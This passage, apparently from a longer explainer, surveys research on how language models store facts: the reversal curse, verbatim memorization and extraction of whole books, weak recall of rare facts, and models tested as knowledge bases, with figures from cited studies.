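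Conklin and colleagues found a stronger correlation (0.76) with preference information, which measures how much a model's states reveal about which of two responses people preferred. Preference information also predicted scores on IFEval (0.39), a test of following precise instructions such as word limits, while optimality did not (0.07). The kind of information a model keeps may therefore matter more than how efficiently it is stored, at least in post-trained models.

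Conklin and colleagues report correlations adjusted for the number of weights but not for loss, so it is unclear whether optimality predicts anything that loss doesn't. In OLMo2 7B, optimality improved while the loss was still slowly falling.

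## Training experiments on recall in one direction

The networks that learned invented biographies answered questions that went in the same direction as their training text, from a person's name to an attribute. Giving the attribute and asking for the name tests whether a network can use a stored fact in both directions, and usually it can't.

### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained it a little further, on short statements about people who don't exist. Some statements put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. There were 30 facts of each kind, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers then asked about every fact in both directions, using new wordings:

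| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

A model can answer wrongly and still assign the correct answer a higher probability than a random one. To check for this, the researchers gave the models descriptions and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They found no significant difference at any model size. In one run of the largest model, the correct name had a surprisal of 15.1 bits and the random name 14.8. Using more documents or other models did not help, nor did adding facts stated in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible.

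GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. Asked about 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked who her son was. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 may have learned in post-training to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, were also much better at naming the parent.

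Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in networks they trained from scratch, so fine-tuning isn't the cause. Each biography began with the person's name. The researchers trained and tested the networks on questions much as in their capacity experiments, but these questions asked for names, a task they call inverse search. Accuracy was near zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Larger networks, more data and more varied wording didn't help, but accuracy improved when the biographies gave some attributes before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%.

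### What an ideal compressor would do

For an ideal model, the order of two pieces of information doesn't affect their total cost in bits. By the chain rule of probability,

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. Taking logarithms, the cost of A plus the cost of B given A equals the cost of B plus the cost of A given B.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9. For "3 × 4 = 12", the costs in bits are:

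| Reading direction | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 3.170 | 3.170 | 0 | 0 | 6.340 |
| Right to left | 0 | 2.000 | 1.585 | 2.755 | 6.340 |

From left to right, each factor is one of nine possibilities, and together they determine the product. From right to left, the final 2 comes first and is fairly informative, because only 12 of the 81 products end in 2. The total number of bits is the same in both directions, although it is distributed differently across the digits.

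The same reasoning applies to a link between two names. Suppose 1,024 composers each wrote one opera. A composer's name takes 10 bits to encode, and so does an opera's title. A model that hasn't learned who wrote what needs 20 bits for a pair, while one that has needs only 10, whichever name comes first. If a collection of text contains both "A composed B" and "B is by A", an ideal compressor would need to learn the link only once. After processing the pair in one order, it could encode the second name in the other order in almost no bits.

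Berglund and colleagues in effect measured this saving when they compared correct and random names, and they found it was about zero. The fine-tuned model, given a fact in reverse for the first time, would need about as many bits to encode the name as if it had never been trained on the fact.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace this to the training objective. Left-to-right training on "A is B" adjusts P(A) and P(B | A), but the loss doesn't require the model's answer to a question about B to agree with them. Someone could still find the right name by giving the model each of the 30 invented names in turn and seeing which one makes the description most probable. The weights therefore contain information that would identify the name, but the model doesn't carry out this search when it predicts the next token. The entropy is the same in both directions,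 but prediction takes more computation in one of them, as with the pseudorandom text that is easy to predict only if the seed comes first.

Text compresses almost equally well in both directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. The forward and backward losses were 2.88 and 2.902 nats per token in English, and 2.788 and 2.862 in French. The forward network consistently did slightly better, but the gap is far too small to explain accuracies of 97% and 0%. Unlike the backward network, a model with the reversal curse has only been trained to predict forwards.

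### Training in other orders

The most direct remedy is to train on each text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, tried this on made-up pairs of names. The training data contained every pair in one direction and half of them in the other as well, and the test asked for the missing reversals:

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
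|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary text and text with all words reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary text and reversed text with names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The networks in the first row failed at compression as well as logic. The shortest description of their training data would list each pair once and add a rule that pairs work both ways. A network that had learned this rule would have passed the test, so these networks probably stored the two directions separately for the pairs they saw in both orders.

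Reversed text teaches a model to recall a name only from the cues that come before it. Reversing the invented biographies puts the name last, after all the attributes. Networks trained on the reversed biographies could recover 99% of full names from all six attributes but almost none from a birth date alone. For real celebrities, the improvement was small. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, a model with 1.4 billion weights trained with reversed text named the celebrity child 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

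Another remedy is to hide random parts of a text and train the network to fill them in from the rest, so that it learns to predict in every order. When Kitouni and colleagues varied the hidden share from almost nothing to almost everything, their networks answered simple questions perfectly in both directions. They also recovered 68% of full names from birth dates, though this took many more passes through the data than the forward direction. On questions about Wikipedia articles, small networks trained this way scored higher than left-to-right networks in reverse (7.9% against 4.3%) but lower in the forward direction (11% against 14%).

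A model also has to learn which statements are reversible. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that even "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". In a test with one-way relations, the networks trained in every order didn't wrongly infer the reverse.

Diffusion language models apply the same idea on a larger scale. They start with a fully hidden answer and fill it in over several steps, in no fixed order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, on 2.3 trillion tokens. It performed about equally well in both directions and beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. The researchers cite an earlier estimate that such models need 16 times as much computation as left-to-right models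 to reach the same likelihood, but they caution that the two kinds of likelihood aren't directly comparable. If the estimate is even roughly right, a model can compress text less efficiently and still be better at reversing facts.

Networks trained on facts in every order may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined networks that had learned to answer reversed questions by training to fill in hidden words. When the researchers changed the training so that the networks never had to predict the first name in a fact, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. In the networks that succeeded, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. Some distance is expected because the two states lead to different answers. But a simple classifier also couldn't tell the change in state between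 a fact and its reverse apart from the change between that fact and certain others, which in one type of network included unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the networks probably store two entries, though their method could have missed a more complicated connection. If they are right, these networks recall facts in both directions by storing each link twice, which an ideal compressor wouldn't need to do.

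### A remedy without reversed facts

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary left-to-right training but added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. A model with 1 billion weights that had learned the husbands of various women could then name those men's wives about half the time, up from almost never.

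They explain this with a proof about a one-layer Transformer. Among the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent tends to favour those with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when the rows of a table of numbers resemble one another. A simplified version of their argument uses a table of how strongly each name in a question points to each name as an answer:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
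|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | ? |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The lower-left 1 represents the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and the other two 1s come from the added sentences. The missing entry represents the reversed fact. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if this entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the preference for a small norm fills in the reversed fact. Without the added sentences, the other two 1s would be 0s, and the norm would be 1 if the missing entry were 0 and 2 if it were 1. The same preference would then set the entry to 0.

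This is close to the idea that simple descriptions generalize, since a table with identical rows takes fewer numbers to write down. It also shows that a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee reversal, because the simplest solution depends on the rest of the training data. The proof assumes that the network represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which is at best approximately true of real models.

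### Facts in the prompt

Models that can't reverse a fact stored in their weights can usually reverse one in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a statement about an invented celebrity in GPT-3's prompt, nearly every version of the model answered the reversed question correctly 100% of the time.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same data. Gemini 1.5 Flash almost always answered reversed questions correctly when it had the entire celebrity dataset in its prompt and four names to choose from. After fine-tuning on the dataset, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question. The researchers then gave a model the training statements in its prompt, had it write rephrasings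 and reversals of them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the dataset in the prompt.

Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better when the facts were part of a larger system. In a made-up hierarchy of categories, the model reversed relations more often than expected by chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to infer the reversed relation. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may more easily infer that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings.

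Newer models still do worse on reversed questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model correctly answered two direct and two reversed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, leading models failed to recall 25–33% of them.

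The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not in multiple-choice tests. We would expect this if the link is stored in the forward direction, because each option gives the model a name from which to check the fact. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped especially with reversed questions. It may let a model propose candidates and check them, or find another route to the answer. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li saw GPT-4 find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number.

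### Three readings of the failure

The reversal curse doesn't make a language model a worse compressor of training text in which each fact appears in only one order, because being able to reverse those facts would save no bits. A model can compress such text very well and still fail every reversed question. But if facts appear in both orders in different documents, learning each direction separately wastes bits. The waste may be small in practice, because both orders often appear in the same document. The model can then predict the second from the first, which is still in its context, without having stored the link in its weights. This may also be why trained models are so good at reversing facts given in the prompt.

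*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) instead attributes the failure to a limitation of Transformers. This general explanation is hard to reconcile with the remedies, since LLaDA is a Transformer and Ma and colleagues needed only extra sentences. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a Transformer trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero. The narrower claim that Transformers tend to store the two directions separately, even when they learn both, is more plausible.

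The evidence best fits the view that language models compress text well in the order they read it, but compress the facts behind it poorly. This shortfall can be measured using the chain rule, but its cause is the direction of training. Loss of information can't be the main cause, because the same weights produce a fact when the question follows the order of the training text.

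## Copied passages and rare facts in deployed models

In the reversal experiments, networks stored the link between two names but could follow it in only one direction. Widely used models are also uneven in what they retain. Some can recite a whole novel almost word for word, yet get simple questions about obscure people wrong. Llama 3.1 405B has less than half a bit of storage per token of its training text, but this average doesn't show how much it kept of any particular token.

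### How researchers measure copying

The usual test for verbatim memorization is to give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues with the exact original words. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if the model does this while always choosing its most probable next token. Suppose a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

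"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. The test passages came from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public collection on which the models were trained. Each model had to produce the last 50 tokens of a passage, or about 25 words. A tenfold increase in weights raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data. The largest model completed 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450, so tests with short prompts can miss text that the weights contain.

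Those percentages come from a sample that deliberately includes many repeated passages. Across the whole Pile, the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the text.

A model can also complete a passage correctly because the passage is easy to predict. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so GPT-Neo must have memorized most of the passages it completed.

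In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's apparent copying is ordinary prediction. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but also about 1.8% of the later ones, which it couldn't have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent copying was therefore ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and just one of the later ones, which contained text from before the cutoff. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorization, unlike a match of only a few words.

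### Whole books

Averages over random passages can't show whether a model has stored a particular book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved through each book about 10 characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

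Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and for most of the 200 books the extracted passages covered less than 2% of the text. But it had memorized Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. The table shows the share of two books made up of passages that each model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, on average. All three models had trained on both books.

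| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all 304 pages of the Harry Potter book when prompted with its first few words. The output scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

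Repetition on the web probably explains much of why models memorize more of some books than others. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines. Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete a few passages from one of them, including a verse from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech that the book quotes.

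Commercial models have memorized books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. Counting only long stretches of nearly exact text, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also yielded at least 94% of three other books, two of them out of copyright. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

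The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of what its weights contain.

The results refute Chiang's claim that someone looking for an exact sequence of words in ChatGPT will never find it, at least as a claim about language models in general. They are consistent with the limits on storage, because a model can hold thousands of complete books and still have no room for the wording of most of its training text. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. At the 0.60 bits per byte that Qwen3-14B needed for news, its exact wording would take about 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. Llama 3.1 70B could store about 250 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight, so 10,000 novels of that length would use less than 1% of its capacity.

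### Degrees of copying

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) adopts a refinement of Chiang's JPEG analogy in which some parts of the image are much sharper than others. Training preserves memorized passages losslessly or almost losslessly, and it discards or transforms much of the rest.

Memorization also ranges widely between perfect copies and lost text. Cooper and colleagues (2026) paired books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, which the model couldn't have seen. They removed quotations of older material from the newer books, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a Hunger Games prequel. The most predictable 50-token passage left in each new book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They counted a passage from the older book as memorized if its probability was higher than that.

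By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But few of these passages would ever appear in the model's output. The model was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to produce it.

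Converting the probabilities to surprisal makes the range easier to see:

| 50-token passage | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One the model recites almost every time | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| One that just counts as extracted in the study of 200 books | 0.001 | 10 |
| The most predictable passage in an unseen book | 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ | 70 to 90 |
| Typical news, at Qwen3-14B's rate | about 10⁻³⁶ | 120 |

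Someone with the model would need almost no extra bits to rebuild a passage the model can recite, so the weights contain the whole text. A passage that takes 40 extra bits to rebuild is partly in the weights, since even the most predictable unseen prose takes 70 or more. Because the weights preserve some passages more fully than others, it is inaccurate to call them as a whole either a lossless or a lossy copy of the training data.

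Courts have begun to consider whether weights contain copies in the legal sense. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. In another 2025 case, a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The cases involved different models and evidence. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy of a particular work only when that work is easy to extract. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of the Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

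### Facts that few documents mention

A model can store a fact without storing any sentence that states it, so facts need their own tests. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, because when they read a sample of 300 of the documents they had counted, a third contained enough information to answer the relevant question and another 27% contained something useful.

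Accuracy depended strongly on the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

People who had the right Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Language models showed the same pattern when the researchers put the right paragraph in the prompt. The models therefore struggled with obscure facts because they had trouble remembering them, not because the questions were harder to understand.

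Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web pages, then trained another after removing every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but accuracy barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

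In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues used popularity as a stand-in for the number of documents. Their PopQA dataset has 14,000 questions about people, places and works, ranked by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Larger models did better overall, but nearly all the improvement was on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a nationality from a name.

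Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, divided subjects into three groups that each received a third of the total attention, measured by such things as votes, page views or the number of recorded facts. The least popular group was by far the largest, and it contained over 99.9% of films. Models could answer "unsure":

| Popularity of subject | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 wrong | Llama 2 70B correct | Llama 2 70B wrong |
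|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40.3% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 30.3% |
| Medium | 33.4% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| Low | 19.0% | 15.9% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 were less than half as accurate on the least popular subjects as on the most popular. Even on the top tenth of the most popular group, GPT-4 answered only 46% of questions correctly. As subjects became more obscure, GPT-4 expressed uncertainty more often, while Llama 2 gave more wrong answers.

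### How far newer models have closed the gap

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ weights to match people on rare facts, about a million times as many as the largest recent open models have. This estimate now looks too pessimistic, because newer models recall many obscure facts with far fewer weights. The newer tests use different questions, though, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

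*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models, without search, on rare facts with more than one documented answer. Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 almost always gave at least one of the answers, so they would score almost perfectly on a test that accepts any one. They gave the complete set only about half the time, with Kimi-K3 highest at 52.4%. Open models with fewer than 10 billion weights gave the complete set 5.5% of the time on average.

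Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia test, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, also compared popular and obscure subjects. When given the passage leading up to a fact, leading models completed popular facts only a few percentage points more often than obscure ones. When they had to answer questions without the passage, the gap often exceeded 25%. Most of the obscure facts were therefore in the weights, but the models couldn't recall them when asked an ordinary question. Reasoning before answering helped especially with obscure facts.

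Wikipedia makes such a test easier because developers value it as training data, so even a fact from a little-visited page may have appeared in training many times. *PaperScorer* (2026) tested models on something harder, whether conferences had accepted or rejected particular research papers. GPT-5.5 recognized many of the papers and sometimes claimed to remember the decision, but it was right only 50–73% of the time. Even this range overstated its recall, because it said "accept" for 65% of the papers it claimed to remember from ICLR, a major machine learning conference. After correcting for this bias, its accuracy was 44%, no better than a coin toss. Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to remember the decisions for at most 4% of the ICLR papers. The leading models have closed much of the gap for obscure facts in an encyclopedia, but a model that recognizes a subject may still be unable to recall a particular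 detail about it.

### Whether frequency effects are evidence of compression

If language models compress their training data, they should remember frequent facts best. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented birth dates contains 16 bits of information. If a model hasn't stored the date, encoding it takes those 16 bits every time it appears. Storing it saves 16,000 bits over 1,000 appearances but only 32 over two. A model with limited space therefore does best by storing the most frequent facts first until the space runs out. A larger model should have room for rarer facts, and Mallen and colleagues found that larger models could reliably answer questions about somewhat less popular subjects than smaller models could.

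Some learners, such as databases, store a fact from one document as reliably as a fact from a thousand. But a learner might favour frequent facts for reasons other than lack of space. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so a network may need to see a fact many times even if it has room to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored only about half as much per weight when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. Larger models may also learn more from each appearance, which would explain the PopQA result equally well.

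Poor recall of the conference decisions is hard to explain by lack of space alone. Each decision has two possible outcomes, so it contains at most one bit, and a hundred thousand of them would take up less space than the text of *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-5.5 also already recognizes many of the papers. Still, all such obscure details together might exceed a model's capacity, and there is no way to tell during training which ones people will ask about.

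Differences between models of similar size also suggest that training matters more than capacity. Using the 0.1% threshold, Cooper and colleagues could extract 49.1% of the novel *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B. All three should be able to store about the same amount of text. Their training data may have contained different numbers of copies of the book, and the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek haven't disclosed whether they trained their models on all of it.

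Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment could have helped separate the two explanations. If space was the limit, removing 30% of the training text should have left more room for the facts in the remaining documents, and the retrained model should have recalled some of those facts better. But the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had removed, partly because the retrained model had also trained for 30% fewer steps. Their result shows that seeing a fact more often improves recall, which both explanations predict.

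Limited space probably accounts for a larger share of the errors in small models than in large ones. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models had stored more of the facts, but that size alone didn't necessarily make the stored facts easier to recall. The largest models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test, so lost information can't explain most of their remaining failures on those facts.

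## Language models queried as knowledge bases

People often compare language models to databases because a model's weights contain many facts that anyone can request in plain language. This comparison sets a higher standard than the JPEG analogy, since a database has to return the right record every time, not just something that resembles it. Unlike a database, which either contains a record or doesn't, a model can identify a research paper but be unable to report whether a conference accepted it.

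### Facts as blanks to fill in

A knowledge base is a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Building one from text takes a chain of programs that find names, match them to the people or things they refer to, and identify the relations between them. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could do the same job. They mainly studied BERT, a 2018 Google network that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Their test, LAMA, turns each triple into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". A fact counts as known if the model ranks the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. BERT had no further training for the task.

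The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations:

| Method | Right word ranked first |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for each relation | 22.0% |
| Extraction program that matches names by spelling | 6.1% |
| Extraction program with perfect matching of names | 33.8% |
| BERT-large (340 million weights) | 32.3% |

The extraction program had a big advantage because it received sentences known to state the facts. BERT did best on one-to-one relations (74.5%), such as capitals, and much worse when both subject and object could have several partners (24.3%). Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. For example, it named IBM as the developer of a software kit made by Oracle. Petroni and colleagues regarded the scores as a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the models, since wording the queries differently might have produced better results.

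In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used ordinary questions instead of blanks. They fine-tuned T5, another Google model, on questions and answers, then gave it new questions with no documents to consult. On quiz questions, accuracy rose from 29.1% with 220 million weights to 50.1% with 11 billion. It reached 60.5% after extra training on filling in names and dates in Wikipedia sentences. On a set of web questions, the best version of T5 slightly outperformed systems that searched for answers, but it did not on the other two datasets. The researchers also checked by hand 150 answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% were, so the scores probably understate the model's knowledge.

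Roberts and colleagues also listed T5's limitations. It gave no sources for its answers, it made up plausible answers when its confidence was low, and nobody could explicitly update or remove a fact. A database can store sources, return nothing when no record matches, and let users update or remove facts. It also gives the same answer however someone phrases the query, and users can search its records by any field.

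### An answer or nothing

A database with no record of someone's birthplace returns nothing, but BERT always ranks some word first, so some of its correct answers could be guesses. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* with a new set of facts for the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer was equally common. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on the original facts to 16.5% on the new ones, because it kept giving much the same answers. Its five most frequent answers for each relation still made up 52% of its responses, although the five most common correct answers covered only 7.8% of the questions.

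The researchers then hid the subject as well, so that BERT saw only "___ was born in ___". For more than half the relations, its predictions for the second blank had a correlation above 0.6 with those it made when it could see the subject, so the prompt alone was determining much of the answer.

Higher scores from better prompts may not mean that a model is recalling facts better. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched for prompts automatically and raised the LAMA score from 31.1% to 39.6%. But Cao and colleagues found that some successful prompts described the wrong relation. When the test was about where people had worked, "was born in" got 40.3% right and "used to work in" only 11.0%, because the first wording happened to favour cities that were common in the test. Adding examples to the prompt, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", raised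 accuracy to 36.2%, but mainly by showing BERT what type of answer to give. Among candidates of the right type, the correct one moved up in the ranking 33% of the time and down 31%.

A good predictor of text that hasn't stored a person's birthplace should give each city a probability that matches how often people in general come from there, because this minimizes expected surprisal. We can measure what a model has stored about one person by comparing the surprisal of the correct answer with and without the name. If the name raises the probability of "London" from 0.20 to 0.25, it contributes 0.3 bits. If it raises "Florence" from 0.005 to 0.5, it contributes 6.6 bits. LAMA counts each as one correct answer if the model ranks the correct city first.

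However, BERT's 16.5% on the even set of facts is about ten times the best possible score from giving the same answer every time, so it wasn't only guessing from the prompt. Some of the rest of its score came from clues in the names, such as an Italian-sounding name that suggests Italy. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that the smaller version of BERT scored 32.5% on the Wikidata facts and 23.3% without the questions whose answers were easy to guess.

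### The same answer to every wording

A language model should give the same answer for "*Homeland* originally aired on ___" and "*Homeland* premiered on ___". In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 such wordings for 38 relations, called ParaRel. They made the task easier by letting models choose only from answers that were correct for some subject of the relation. Even so, BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings of the same fact only 61.1% of the time.

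No single figure measured BERT-large's factual knowledge, because its answers changed with the wording of the questions. It answered 48.1% of the questions correctly in their original wording, 65.7% in at least one wording and 29.5% in every wording. Consistency isn't enough by itself, since a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists studies that found similar inconsistencies between languages, and between statements and their negations.

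Newer, larger models than BERT have a related problem. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of two OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement was true. If all the formats drew on one store, a model that could give a fact in one format should also have been able to give it in the others it had learned to handle. In about half the cases (47.9% for the smaller model and 50.3% for the larger), it couldn't do so by the expected point in training. With a stricter threshold for counting a fact as known, the larger model's figure fell to 33.5%.

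Some of the facts that a model gets right in one question format and wrong in another are probably only partly known, rather than stored separately for each format. Picking the right answer from four options takes at most 2 bits of information, while naming one of 200 equally likely cities takes about 7.6 bits. Consistent with this, facts that a model could produce unaided carried over to other formats much more often than facts it could only pick from a list of options.

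### Keys and values

To update a database, a program finds the record and overwrites it. Doing the same to a language model requires some idea of where its facts are. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's internal state separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that their formula resembles a memory lookup:

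FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Here *x* is the token's internal state, each row of the table *K* is a key, and the matching row of *V* is its value. The layer compares *x* with each key to get a score. The function *f* sets negative scores to zero, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its key's score.

The researchers took 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and found the training passages that gave each key its highest scores. Readers found at least one pattern in the passages for every key. One key responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and another to passages about television shows. In the upper layers, the next word a value ranked highest matched the word that followed its key's highest-scoring passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

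However, a layer usually combines weak contributions from hundreds of values instead of looking up a single record. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value.

### Editing one fact

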